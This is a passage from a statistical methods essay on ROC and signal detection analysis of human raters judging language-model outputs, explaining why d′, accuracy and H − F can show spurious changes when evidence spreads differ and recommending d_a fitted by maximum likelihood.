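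A common alternative, the 1/(2N) rule, replaces rates of 0 with 1/(2N) and rates of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items in the class, and leaves all other rates unchanged. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared this rule with the log-linear rule in thousands of simulated experiments. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2N) rule could underestimate or overestimate it. The bias grew quickly at lenient cut-offs, so a correction can distort the most lenient points of a rating ROC more than the others. When the true d′ was 1, the false-alarm rate was 0.95 and the experiment had 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d′ of only 0.56.

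Hautus recommends merging neighbouring steps where possible, so that every rate comes from real counts. If no incorrect output had received a 5, the researcher could combine the 5s with the 4s, leaving three points on the curve instead of four. Merging the same steps in both training conditions also makes sense, because fewer steps tend to lower the trapezoidal AUC.

### Raters who use only the ends

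Suppose the raters in the invented data had given every output they approved a 5 and every output they rejected a 1. Their verdicts would be the same, but the plot would have a single point, joined by straight lines to the corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under those lines is (1 + H − F)/2, which is 0.71 before training instead of 0.76. This drop of 0.05 is larger than the difference of 0.03 between the two training conditions, so a change in how raters use the scale could look like a change in discrimination.

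In *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills*, Whiteford, Goh and colleagues (2023) asked 75 people to judge on a five-step scale whether melodies were the same or different. One participant was confident on every trial, which left a single point on the ROC curve, so the researchers had to drop that person from their test of equal variance.

Skipped ratings can cause a similar problem. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) examines a study in which ten radiologists looked for polyps in bowel scans from 107 patients. The radiologists were supposed to give a low confidence score to anything they considered but dismissed, but they scored only what they believed to be polyps. The analysts entered a zero for patients without a score, and the resulting scores formed two separate peaks. The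 median radiologist raised false alarms in only two patients, so the observed points lay near the left edge of the plot and the rest of any fitted curve was extrapolated. For one radiologist, the area under the curve was 0.74 without fitting and 0.92 or 0.95 with fitting, depending on the program.

With so few points, worse ratings can even increase the area under a fitted curve. Mallett and colleagues raised one radiologist's scores for two healthy patients from 40 and 50 to 70. This should have counted against the radiologist, but the fitted area rose from 0.84 to 0.96. The trapezoidal AUC can't rise this way, because raising a healthy patient's rating never improves how that patient is ranked against a diseased one. Mallett and colleagues chose the five radiologists they discuss to illustrate the problems, so other data may have fewer of them. A study of model outputs can avoid the missing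 scores by requiring a rating for every output, including those the rater rejects.

### Reversed scales and pooled raters

A rater who thinks 1 means "surely correct" produces a curve below the diagonal. If everyone had reversed the scale before training, the area would have been 1 − 0.76 = 0.24. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, attribute areas below 0.5 to either this kind of confusion or sampling error. Sampling error is a real possibility when one rater has judged only a few dozen outputs.

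A few raters who used the scale backwards are hard to spot once all the ratings are in one table. If one rater in ten did this and the raters were otherwise alike, the area under the pooled curve would drop from 0.76 to 0.71, and all four points would still lie well above the diagonal. Drawing a separate curve for each rater would reveal the error. A mistake in converting "A or B" answers into confidence that the output is correct would also reverse the ratings for the affected outputs.

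Pooling also lowers the curve when raters differ only in how strictly they use the scale, as in the earlier example of two raters. If ten raters each judge equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, only a tenth of the pairs of correct and incorrect outputs in the pooled table were rated by the same person. In the rest, a strict rater's 4 for a correct output may be compared with a lenient rater's 5 for an incorrect one, which counts as an error even if neither rater put two outputs in the wrong order.

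Pooling can also change the shape of the curve. In *Problematic effects of aggregation in zROC analysis and a hierarchical modeling solution*, Morey, Pratte and Rouder (2008) show for memory experiments that pooling over people or items distorts estimates of how widely the evidence varies, which is what a test of equal variance is meant to measure. Stanislaw and Todorov would combine data only from people with similar strictness and discrimination. When each rater has judged enough outputs, averaging the areas under their separate curves avoids comparing one person's 4 with another person's 5. Otherwise, the researcher can still plot the individual curves, however ragged, to see whether the pooled curve resembles them.

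### The mix of correct and incorrect outputs

F and H are rates within each class, so halving the number of incorrect outputs before training, to 15, 15, 15, 25 and 30 from the top, would not move any point on the curve. Estimates of F would be less precise, but not systematically higher or lower.

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of correct and incorrect outputs. With 200 of each, raters who follow the approval rule are right 71% of the time before training and 67% after. With 200 correct outputs and only 20 incorrect ones, the same H and F give 72% before training and 81% after, so the comparison reverses. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) criticize the area under the curve for ignoring how common each kind of case is and what each kind of mistake costs. Their criticism is fair if the aim is to predict how many bad outputs would get past raters in everyday use, but ignoring these factors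 is an advantage if the aim is to find out whether raters can still tell good outputs from bad.

The mix of correct and incorrect outputs can still shift the raters' cut-offs, possibly by a lot. Suppose nine outputs in ten are correct and a rater with a d′ of 1 wants to be right as often as possible. Under the equal-variance model, that rater would set the cut-off 2.2 standard deviations lower than for an even mix and approve about 96% of the incorrect outputs. People usually move their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough, according to Landy. The points could then crowd together near the top right corner of the plot, leaving only one long straight line for the strict end of the curve.

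## Testing for equal spread and fitting the unequal-variance model

With four ROC points per training condition, a researcher can plot the points in z units and fit a straight line. The slope of the line estimates s, the spread of evidence for incorrect outputs divided by the spread for correct ones.

### Where the line comes from

As before, treat the evidence as normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for incorrect outputs, so that F = Φ(−k) when the cut-off is at k. For correct outputs, let the average be μ and the standard deviation σ, which no longer has to be 1. The distance from the cut-off to their average is μ − k, which is (μ − k)/σ of their own standard deviations, so H = Φ((μ − k)/σ). Applying z to both rates gives

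z(F) = −k

z(H) = μ/σ − k/σ

Replacing −k in the second equation with z(F) removes the cut-off:

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ)·z(F)

This is the line z(H) = a + s·z(F), with a = μ/σ and s = 1/σ. The intercept a is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations of the correct outputs, and a/s is the same distance in standard deviations of the incorrect outputs. When s is 1, both distances equal d′. Medical papers usually write b for the slope, as *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* does.

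In z units, the points from the invented ratings are:

| Ratings counted as approval | z(F) before | z(H) before | z(F) after | z(H) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | −1.04 | 0.18 | −0.52 | 0.58 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.52 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 3 to 5 | −0.13 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 1.31 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.52 | 1.41 | 1.04 | 1.81 |

All eight points lie within 0.02 of the line z(H) = 1.0 + 0.8·z(F). If the spreads were equal, z(H) − z(F) would be the same at every cut-off. Before training, this difference falls from 1.21 at the strictest cut-off to 1.11, 1.02 and 0.88 at the others, as expected with a slope below 1. *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?* explains that equal spreads give a curve on an ordinary ROC plot that is symmetric about the line from the top left corner to the bottom right. A slope other than 1 makes the curve asymmetric.

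With s = 0.8 and a = 1.0, the evidence for correct outputs has a standard deviation of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and its average is also 1.25. The measure d_a is the distance between the two averages divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. The root mean square is √((1 + 1.25²)/2) = 1.13, so d_a = 1.25/1.13 = 1.10. The formula d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)] gives the same result, because z(H) − s·z(F) equals a at every point on the line.

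The area under the fitted curve, called the *binormal AUC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has more evidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The evidence for the correct output minus the evidence for the incorrect one is normally distributed with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 1.25²) = 1.60. The binormal AUC is therefore Φ(1.25/1.60) = 0.78, which equals Φ(d_a/√2). Both training conditions follow the same line, so both have d_a = 1.10 and a binormal AUC of 0.78.

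A correct formula for d_a should give about the same value at every point on one zROC line, which makes errors easy to check for. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) prints a version that multiplies z(H) by s, when s should multiply z(F). On the "before" points, the correct formula gives 1.11 at the strictest cut-off and 1.09 at the most lenient, but the printed one gives 1.30 and 0.66.

A shortcut recommended in the music study by Whiteford and colleagues fails the same check because, unless s is 1, it depends on where the cut-offs are. Their measure, d′_p, is the average z(H) across all cut-offs minus the average z(F). In the invented data, it is 1.06 before training and 0.95 after, although both conditions lie on the same line. Whiteford and colleagues found that d′_p correlated above 0.9 with d_a across listeners and called it free of bias.

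### Why an ordinary regression line is not enough

The quickest way to estimate s is to fit a least-squares line through the points in z units. For the "before" points, the slope is 0.787, and the usual regression formula gives a standard error of 0.002. With 200 outputs of each kind, a proper calculation gives a standard error of about 0.10, about fifty times as large.

Ordinary regression assumes that the horizontal positions are exact, but F is an estimate, just as H is. *Maximum-likelihood estimation of receiver operating characteristic curve parameters* raises this objection, and the lecture notes by Tan and Pizlo (2005) call least-squares fitting inappropriate for the same reason. Whiteford and colleagues point out that the slope also depends on whether the regression minimises vertical or horizontal distances.

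Regression also assumes that the points' errors are independent. The points on a rating ROC are cumulative, so the 114 correct outputs rated 5 count towards all four hit rates. A chance surplus of 5s would raise all four points together. They would still lie close to a straight line, and you could not tell from their small scatter how far the whole line had moved.

For the same reason, a high R² is weak evidence that the underlying distributions are normal. No pair of normal distributions produces the straight ROC H = 0.5 + 0.5F, yet a regression line through four of its points (F = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) in z units has an R² of 0.97.

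Least squares also gives every point the same weight, although z is much less certain for rates near 0 or 1. This may explain a contradiction in Cacioli's results. Cacioli tested how well language models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, measuring confidence as the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens, or word fragments, of its answer. For Llama-3-8B-Base, a model without instruction training, Cacioli divided confidence into 20 bins of equal width. Least squares gave a slope of 0.78, which means that evidence varies more for correct answers than for wrong ones, but maximum likelihood gave 1.17, which means the opposite.

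Cacioli's follow-up, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), used eight bins with roughly equal numbers of answers. Regression then gave 1.18 for the same model on the same questions. Nearly empty bins at the ends of the scale probably caused the earlier figure of 0.78.

### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood fits the model directly to the counts. For any trial values of a, s and the four cut-offs, the model gives a probability for each rating. For instance, the probability that an incorrect output gets a 4 is the area under the left-hand bell between the cut-offs on either side of that rating. A program multiplies each of the ten counts by the logarithm of its probability and adds the results. It then adjusts the six values until the sum, called the log-likelihood, is as large as possible. The standard errors depend on how sharply the log-likelihood falls away from its peak.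 Dorfman and Alf published an algorithm for rating data in 1969, and Tan and Pizlo refer their students to it.

For the "before" counts, the estimates are a = 0.99 (standard error 0.11) and s = 0.79 (standard error 0.10), so s plausibly lies between about 0.6 and 1.0. The slope is almost the same as the least-squares slope because these invented points fall so close to a line, but the estimate of its uncertainty is now realistic.

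Researchers can fit the unequal-variance model without special software because it is an ordinal regression, as Ben-Shachar (2022) shows with code in *Ordinal Regression as a Model for Signal Detection*. The rating is the ordered outcome, the output's true label is the predictor, and a probit link supplies the normal distributions. To let the spreads differ, the researcher makes the scale, as well as the average, depend on the label, which takes one extra term in the R function `clm`. The function reports the logarithm of σ, so a coefficient of 0.22 means σ = 1.25 and s = 0.8.

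The post says that equal variance is "almost always not true", but its own example doesn't clearly show unequal variance. In the output, which R-bloggers reposted, the signal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.96. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 1.03, so it includes 1, the value under equal variance.

Writing the model as a regression also helps when there are many raters. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* extends it to multilevel models, which avoid the problems with pooled curves because they can estimate separate cut-offs for each rater as well as what the raters have in common.

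Researchers who have only approvals and rejections from many people might consider the model in *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses*. It estimates unequal spreads by making assumptions about how discrimination and cut-offs vary across the population, including that a person's discrimination is independent of their cut-off. Graded ratings are a safer way to estimate s because this independence could easily fail among raters. Careful raters might be both stricter and better at finding errors.

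### Testing whether s differs from 1

To test equal variance, fit the model twice, once with s fixed at 1 and once with s free. On a five-step scale, this leaves three degrees of freedom for the first model and two for the second. The misfit of each model is

G² = 2 × Σ count × ln(count/expected count)

where the sum runs over all ten counts. Before training, G² is 3.5 for the equal-variance model. The 5% limit with three degrees of freedom is 7.8, so this model fits acceptably, even though the counts follow a line with a slope of 0.8. With s free, G² falls almost to zero.

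The likelihood-ratio test checks whether this fall is larger than chance would produce. With one extra parameter, the fall must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. Two other criteria penalize the extra parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of 2, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the natural logarithm of the number of judgements, which is 6.0 for 400 judgements and 6.7 for 800.

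| Invented data | Before | After | Both, sharing one s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in G² when s is free | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| p-value | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Model preferred by AIC | Unequal | Unequal | Unequal |
| Model preferred by BIC | Equal | Equal | Equal |

Selecting by BIC gives the wrong model every time. Doubling every "before" count would double the fall in G² to 6.9, just enough for BIC to give the right model. A study with 400 outputs per condition that "finds no evidence of unequal variance" therefore provides very little information about s.

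Large samples have the opposite problem. In Cacioli's earlier paper, with 3,000 or 5,000 questions per condition, the unequal-variance model had the lower AIC and BIC in all 42 conditions. This established that the spreads differed under the model, but not which was larger, since regression and maximum likelihood gave opposite answers for Llama-3-8B-Base. Reporting s with a confidence interval is more useful than reporting only which model was selected. It also seems sensible to leave s free when comparing training conditions, whatever the test result, because this adds only one parameter.

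The last column of the table assumes that both conditions have the same s. Training could change how much the errors vary, so researchers should first check whether separate slopes fit better. In the invented data, separate slopes make almost no difference.

Tests on single raters need many judgements per person. Trippas and colleagues fitted the unequal-variance model to their students' ratings of arguments, with five cut-offs, a mean and a standard deviation for each student. The model fitted badly by G² in only 8 of 228 cases, fewer than the 11 or so that a 5% test would reject by chance. But each fit used at most 64 judgements, so the test could have detected only large failures. Chen, Heathcote and colleagues (2023), in *Greater target or lure variability?*, planned 768 memory judgements per person for each type of item in their first experiment. They argue that the number of trials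 per participant is likely to matter more in ROC studies than the number of participants.

### When the fit breaks down

If raters almost never give high ratings to incorrect outputs, several points lie on or near the left edge of the plot. Maximum likelihood can then produce an extreme value of s and a fitted curve that is a vertical line joined to a horizontal one. Statisticians call such data *degenerate*. The program may still print an area under the curve, as it did in the bowel-scan study by Mallett and colleagues.

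Chen and colleagues had this problem when people had to remember only three or six items. Some participants did so well that they used only the high-confidence keys. Each of them had a single false-alarm rate, so their points formed a vertical line in z units with no usable slope. The study's points system may have contributed. A high-confidence answer won or lost 3 points, a medium one 2 and a low one 1, so anyone more than 50% sure could expect to gain most by claiming high confidence. Another participant's slope was 5.42 because the false-alarm rate rose by only 0.007 from the strictest cut-off to the most lenient.

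Merging sparse steps can help with such data. A multilevel fit also helps, because it pulls extreme individual values towards the group average. When one rater's slope cannot be estimated, Trippas and colleagues suggest using the other participants' average s as an alternative to setting it to 1.

A fitted curve can also dip below the diagonal. The line z(H) = a + s·z(F) crosses the diagonal where z(F) = a/(1 − s). In the invented data this happens at z(F) = 5, where raters would approve more than 99.9999% of incorrect outputs, which is too close to the corner to see on a plot. With a = 0.6 and s = 0.4, the crossing is at z(F) = 1, or F = 0.84. Under the model, raters using more lenient cut-offs would approve a larger share of incorrect outputs than of correct ones.

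*Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* (Hillis, Smith and Chen, 2022) calls these dips "hooks" and plots some extreme cases. The hook appears in the upper right corner when s is far below 1 and in the lower left corner when s is far above 1. It forms because the wider bell extends past the narrower one at both ends. If correct outputs have the wider bell, the very least convincing outputs should mostly be correct, which is hard to believe of real raters. Hillis and colleagues report that earlier work by Pan and Metz found no hooks in curves fitted to reliable data. A visible hook is therefore more likely to come from sparse data than from the raters' judgement.

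*Proper* models rule out hooks. One kind keeps the two normal distributions but assumes that raters order outputs by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often evidence of a given strength comes from a correct output as from an incorrect one. Its curve never crosses the diagonal. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* reviewed 51 radiology studies. Eight reported using only parametric methods, and seven of those used Proproc, a program that fits this kind of model.

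Even a proper model extrapolates beyond the points the raters produced, so readers need to see the observed points as well as the curve. Only 4 of the 51 studies plotted both, and the reviewers judged the extrapolation unreasonable in two of those four. Another 31 studies did not say how they had fitted their curves.

### What slopes other studies have found

Most published slopes come from studies of recognition memory, where people decide whether they have studied an item before. Chen and colleagues put the common value at about 0.80, which means the evidence for studied items is about 1.25 times as variable as the evidence for new ones. The invented data have the same slope.

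Chen and colleagues also list exceptions. Studies of police line-ups found more variable evidence for faces that had not been seen before, and a short-term memory study with striped patterns found slopes of 1.1 to 1.3. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce these exceptions using faces and short lists, but the average slopes stayed below 1. They were 0.68 for words and 0.88 for faces with long lists, and 0.47 and 0.77 with three-item lists.

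The same kind of material can give very different slopes when the question changes. *Change detection and repetition detection* reports average slopes of 1.81, 0.85 and 0.82 for three tests of visual working memory in one experiment. A slope from memory research is therefore a poor guide to a study in which people check programs or arguments.

Whiteford and colleagues plot the ROCs of two listeners from their music study. One is nearly symmetric, with a slope close to 1, and the other is clearly lopsided. Across the 74 listeners with usable data, slopes ranged from 0 to 1.57 and averaged 0.794 (95% confidence interval 0.719 to 0.863).

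The difference between the two listeners may be mostly chance, because each judged only 18 "same" and 18 "different" trials. In the invented data, s has a standard error of 0.10 with 200 outputs of each kind, and with 18 it would be about 0.33. The published interval implies that listeners' slopes had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so sampling error alone could account for nearly all of the variation. The average slope is much better evidence against equal variance, but it is imperfect because Whiteford and colleagues used ordinary regression, which tends to flatten the fitted line when there are errors in the horizontal coordinate.

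### Label errors and the slope

Cacioli's later paper is closer to the study of model outputs, although it still measures the models' confidence in their own answers and involves no human raters' ROC. It covers four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The third version, dated July 2026, corrects the labels that say which answers were right. The slopes with the old and new labels were:

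| Model | TriviaQA, old labels | TriviaQA, corrected | Natural Questions, old labels | Natural Questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.30 |

On TriviaQA, the corrected slopes range from 0.78 to 1.18. The models rank in the same order on both question sets, which suggests the differences between them are not just noise. Equal variance is a good approximation for Gemma-2 on TriviaQA but not on Natural Questions.

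The old labels came from a program that compared each answer with a list of accepted ones. It often rejected right answers that appeared inside longer sentences, which lowered the scores of wordy models more. It rejected 53% of the answers that human judges marked right for one model and 26% for another. The corrected program also accepts any answer that contains an accepted phrase. This change raised agreement with human judges from 0.76 to 0.86 and moved Mistral's slope on Natural Questions from 0.64 to 0.87. The new labels still contain errors. In a further check across seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected program rejected were right.

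The direction of such an error is hard to predict. If a scorer filed a random fifth of the correct outputs in the invented "before" data with the incorrect ones, the incorrect group would contain some very convincing outputs. Its spread would grow, and the fitted slope would rise from 0.79 to 0.87. Errors in labelling Mistral's answers lowered its slope on Natural Questions and raised it slightly on TriviaQA. The program's misses were not random, because they depended on answer length, which may be related to confidence. Checking a sample of labels by hand in each training condition is safer than assuming which way the errors push the slope.

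### What to expect from raters of model outputs

There appears to be no published zROC slope for people judging the correctness of language-model outputs. The following is therefore a hypothesis.

Evidence may vary more for incorrect outputs than for correct ones, because errors range from blatant to subtle. Suppose half of the incorrect outputs have blatant errors and half have subtle ones, the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 within each half, and the two averages are 1.5 apart. The standard deviation across all incorrect outputs is then √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25. If correct outputs have a standard deviation of 1, s is about 1.25, the reverse of the usual result for memory. The combined distribution for incorrect outputs isn't exactly normal, so the points in z units would also fall on a slight curve.

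Research on memory gives some reason to doubt that varied outputs produce varied evidence. *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory* (Spanton and Berry, 2020) tested a similar idea, that evidence varies more for studied items because some gain more strength than others during study, and found no support for it. In the first experiment of *Does variability in recognition memory scale with mean memory strength* (Spanton and Berry, 2022), the spread of evidence depended on overall memory strength and not on how varied the items were. A second experiment did find an effect of variety, but the varied items also differed in average strength. There is more reason for doubt if raters check every output with the same few tests.

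Researchers could test the hypothesis by asking experts to sort the incorrect outputs into blatant and subtle errors before anyone analyses the ratings. If the mixture causes a slope above 1, s should fall when they compare the correct outputs with only one group of errors. A slope that stayed above 1 would need another explanation, possibly one that doesn't involve unequal spreads, such as raters guessing on some of the outputs.

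The hypothesis also implies that s could change during training. A model that learns to avoid blatant errors but still makes subtle ones would produce incorrect outputs that look more alike. In the example above, removing all the blatant errors would reduce s from 1.25 to 1. It would also bring the average of the incorrect outputs closer to that of the correct ones, so discrimination would fall.

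## How d′ from one cut-off can report a change that did not happen

Both training conditions in the invented data follow the line z(H) = 1.0 + 0.8·z(F), so the raters discriminate equally well before and after training. A researcher with only the approvals and rejections would have one point per condition and would probably compare the conditions by d′. It falls from 1.11 before training to 0.99 after, a drop of about a tenth that comes entirely from the change in cut-off.

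### Where the error comes from

Every point on a zROC line satisfies z(H) = a + s·z(F). Putting this into the formula for d′ gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = a − (1 − s)·z(F)

When s is 1, the last term disappears and d′ equals a at every cut-off. For any other s, d′ depends on z(F), which rises as raters become more lenient. Greater leniency therefore lowers d′ if s is below 1 and raises it if s is above 1.

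With s = 0.8, for example, lowering the cut-off by one standard deviation of the incorrect outputs lowers d′ by 0.2.

For two conditions on the same curve, a cancels out:

change in d′ = −(1 − s) × [z(F after) − z(F before)]

The size of the error therefore doesn't depend on how well the raters discriminate. When F moves from 0.30 to 0.50, z(F) rises by 0.52, and d′ changes as follows:

| s | Which outputs vary more in evidence | Spurious change in d′ |
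|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Correct | −0.21 |
| 0.8 | Correct | −0.10 |
| 1.0 | Neither | 0 |
| 1.2 | Incorrect | +0.10 |

(The invented points lie slightly off their line, so their d′ falls by 0.11 instead of 0.10.)

The last row matters most if incorrect outputs vary more than correct ones, as they might in studies of model outputs. In that case, if training made the raters both more lenient and worse at discriminating, the spurious rise in d′ could cancel out the real loss and leave d′ unchanged.

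Collecting more judgements makes a false finding more likely. With 200 outputs of each kind per condition, the difference between two d′ values has a standard error of about 0.19, so a spurious change of 0.10 would rarely be significant. It would be significant about half the time with 2,600 of each kind, and about 97% of the time with 10,000.

### Accuracy, H − F and other simple measures

Simpler measures have the same problem, and some have it worse. Here are six measures calculated at the marked approval points of the invented data, which lie on one curve:

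| Measure | Before | After | Stays constant along a curve if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.67 | The ROC is a straight line with slope 1 |
| H − F | 0.42 | 0.34 | The ROC is a straight line with slope 1 |
| H/F | 2.40 | 1.68 | The ROC is a straight line from the corner (0, 0) |
| A′ | 0.80 | 0.77 | Evidence is rectangular or logistic |
| d′ | 1.11 | 0.99 | Evidence is normal with equal spreads |
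| d_a | 1.11 | 1.10 | Evidence is normal, with any spreads |

With equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, accuracy is ½ + (H − F)/2, so accuracy and H − F always move together. They stay constant only if H and F rise by the same amount whenever the cut-off is relaxed. This happens if the evidence for correct outputs and for incorrect outputs is spread evenly over equally wide ranges (rectangular distributions), or if raters guess when they are not certain.

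Normal distributions don't have this property even when their spreads are equal. An equal-variance curve through the "before" point would have H = 0.87 at F = 0.50, so H − F would fall from 0.42 to 0.37. This decrease is about two thirds of the drop in the table.

Any formula based on a single pair of rates, H and F, has to assume some shape for the rest of the ROC curve. This includes A′, which Pollack and Norman introduced in 1964 as a measure free of assumptions. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein point out in *Stop using d′ and start using da* that A′ implies either rectangular or logistic distributions, depending on how good discrimination is.

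### Conclusions that depended on the measure

Levi and colleagues list four fields where the choice of measure may have misled researchers: eyewitness identification, reasoning, social psychology and child welfare.

Police can show a witness the photographs in a line-up all at once or one at a time. Steblay, Dysart and Wells (2011) combined 72 tests with 13,143 participants and compared the two methods by H/F, the ratio of correct to mistaken identifications. The ratio was 7.72 for photographs shown one at a time and 5.78 for photographs shown together. By 2013, 32% of US police precincts were showing line-up photographs one at a time.

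The ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate (H/F) rises when witnesses become stricter. In the invented "before" data, it is 1.3 at the most lenient cut-off and 3.8 at the strictest. Between 2012 and 2014, four research groups used ROCs to compare showing witnesses the photographs one at a time with showing them all together, using 5,411 participants in total. All four found some evidence that witnesses discriminated better when they saw the photographs together, and none found better discrimination when they saw them one at a time. Witnesses who saw them one at a time were mainly less willing to choose anyone.

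Research on reasoning had a similar problem with H − F. People accept about 70% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only about 10% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments the gap is smaller, so H − F is larger when conclusions are unbelievable. For about three decades, researchers tried to explain why people seemed to reason better about conclusions they don't believe.

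A single curve can produce this pattern. On the line from the invented data, F = 0.10 goes with H = 0.49 and F = 0.70 goes with H = 0.92. H − F falls from 0.39 at the first point to 0.22 at the second, although discrimination is the same. Using d′ would not have solved the problem, because it also falls, from 1.26 to 0.90.

Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) collected confidence ratings for such arguments and found curved ROCs that matched d_a. They concluded that believability shifts the cut-off and leaves discrimination unchanged. Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that a threshold model can also produce a curved rating ROC if people spread their certain answers over several steps of the scale. This is a serious objection to the claim that curved ROCs are enough to determine how people reason. But it doesn't make H − F a neutral measure, since the older conclusion also depended on an untested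 model.

In social psychology, it is unclear whether d′ can be trusted. Participants in "shooter" studies see a man holding either a gun or a harmless object and must quickly decide whether to shoot. Of five studies that reported d′ and c, four found that the man's race affected the cut-off but not d′. The fifth, by Greenwald and colleagues (2003), found that race did affect d′. None of the five collected confidence ratings, so we cannot tell from their data whether unequal spreads caused the disagreement.

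In child welfare, Mumpower (2010) measured accuracy by percent correct and found that reports of suspected maltreatment were less accurate for Black children than for White children. When Mumpower and McClelland (2014) used d′ instead, one type of data showed greater accuracy for Black children and another showed slightly greater accuracy for White children. Mansell and colleagues (2011) found curved ROCs for referrals in two New Zealand data sets. Curved ROCs are evidence against using percent correct, but using d′ also requires the curves to be symmetric.

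The closest case to rating model outputs is research on games that teach players to recognise misinformation. Earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* compared players' average ratings of true and false news items, and many concluded that the games worked. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of these studies with ROCs. Players became more inclined to call any item false, but their discrimination did not improve where the true and false items were comparable. In a study of RLHF, a shift in the other direction could make raters look easier to fool even if they discriminated as well as before.

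### How often d′ produces a false finding

Levi and colleagues measured how often these errors lead to statistically significant results, first in simulations and then with people. Both studies concern recognition memory, where a hit means calling a studied item "old".

In the simulations, Levi and colleagues gave each artificial participant identical evidence in two conditions and shifted only the cut-offs, usually by 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 standard deviations. They ran 10,000 simulated experiments for each of 1,476 combinations of settings and used a t-test on each measure. Since discrimination never differed between conditions, a sound measure should have shown a significant difference about 5% of the time.

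The false-positive rate for d′ stayed near 5% when the spreads were equal. It exceeded 5% when they were unequal, reaching 98–100% in experiments with 100 participants and 256 trials per condition. The rate for H − F stayed near 5% only when the evidence had a rectangular distribution. When the evidence was normally distributed, the rate for d_a usually stayed near 5%, whatever the spreads.

The error can be small even when the false-positive rate is 100%. With s = 0.8, moving the cut-off by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations changes d′ by only 0.06 to 0.14. The simulations could detect such small changes because they used the same evidence twice, which removed most of the noise.

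The measure d_a also failed in some settings. With 100 participants and only 64 trials per condition, its false-positive rate was about 10%, which Levi and colleagues attribute to poor estimates of s. They estimated s separately in each condition and used the average for both. When the spreads were equal, d′ usually gave fewer false positives than d_a, because calculating it does not require an estimate of s.

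In Part II of *Stop using d′ and start using da*, the same researchers tested people online. Participants studied 63 words, then rated 126 words on a six-step scale from "new" to "old". They did this twice with different words. Half of the test words were old in both tests, but the researchers asked participants to aim for 30% "old" answers in one test and 70% in the other. Participants actually answered "old" 40.6% and 60% of the time. The average slope was 0.799.

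To estimate error rates, Levi and colleagues randomly divided the 960 participants into "experiments" of various sizes and repeated the division 5,000 times. The table gives the share of experiments in which each measure differed significantly between the two tests:

| Participants per experiment | d_a | d′ | A′ | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.7% | 12.8% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| 48 | 6.1% | 23.7% | 21.9% | 27.0% |
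| 96 | 8.9% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 51.8% |
| 192 | 14.6% | 79.0% | 75.7% | 85.5% |

Levi and colleagues describe the error rate of d_a as approximately 5%, which understates it for the two larger sizes. They attribute the increase to small errors in s and suggest a significance level of 2.5% for experiments with about 100 participants.

Chance may also explain the increase. All the experiments drew on the same 960 people, so any chance difference in that pool would have recurred across them. A difference in d_a of a little over two standard errors across the whole pool would produce rates close to all four in the table. For d′, the difference would have to be about six standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. The evidence against d′ is therefore stronger than the evidence that d_a is free of error.

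Levi and colleagues' method of estimating s also required them to exclude people who had used fewer than three of the ratings in at least one test. They tested 1,485 people and excluded 525, including 269 for whom this was true.

### Zero d′ with real discrimination

The error can be large enough to give a d′ of zero for an observer who can discriminate. Miyoshi and colleagues give the example of an observer whose evidence has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when a visual target is absent, and an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 when it is present. This observer's d_a is 0.39.

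With the cut-off at −1, the share of target-absent trials above it is F = Φ(1) = 0.84. On target-present trials, the cut-off is 1.5, or one standard deviation, below the average, so H is also Φ(1) = 0.84 and d′ is 0. With the cut-off at +1, F is 0.16, H is 0.37 and d′ is 0.67. A researcher could conclude that the observer cannot detect the target in the first case but detects it moderately well in the second.

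The d′ of zero comes from a hook in this observer's ROC, and real raters' ROCs may not have one. But the error also appears well away from the hook. For an observer with the same spreads and a d_a of 1.18, d′ falls from 1.33 at the strict cut-off to 0.67 at the lenient one.

In the 11 detection data sets that Miyoshi and colleagues analysed, d′ averaged 1.85, compared with 1.43 for d_a estimated from confidence ratings. The gap tended to be larger for people with stricter cut-offs (the average correlation was 0.59), as the formula for d′ predicts when s is below 1. Miyoshi and colleagues note that uninformative confidence ratings also lower d_a, so unequal spreads may not account for the whole gap.

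### Response times in place of confidence ratings

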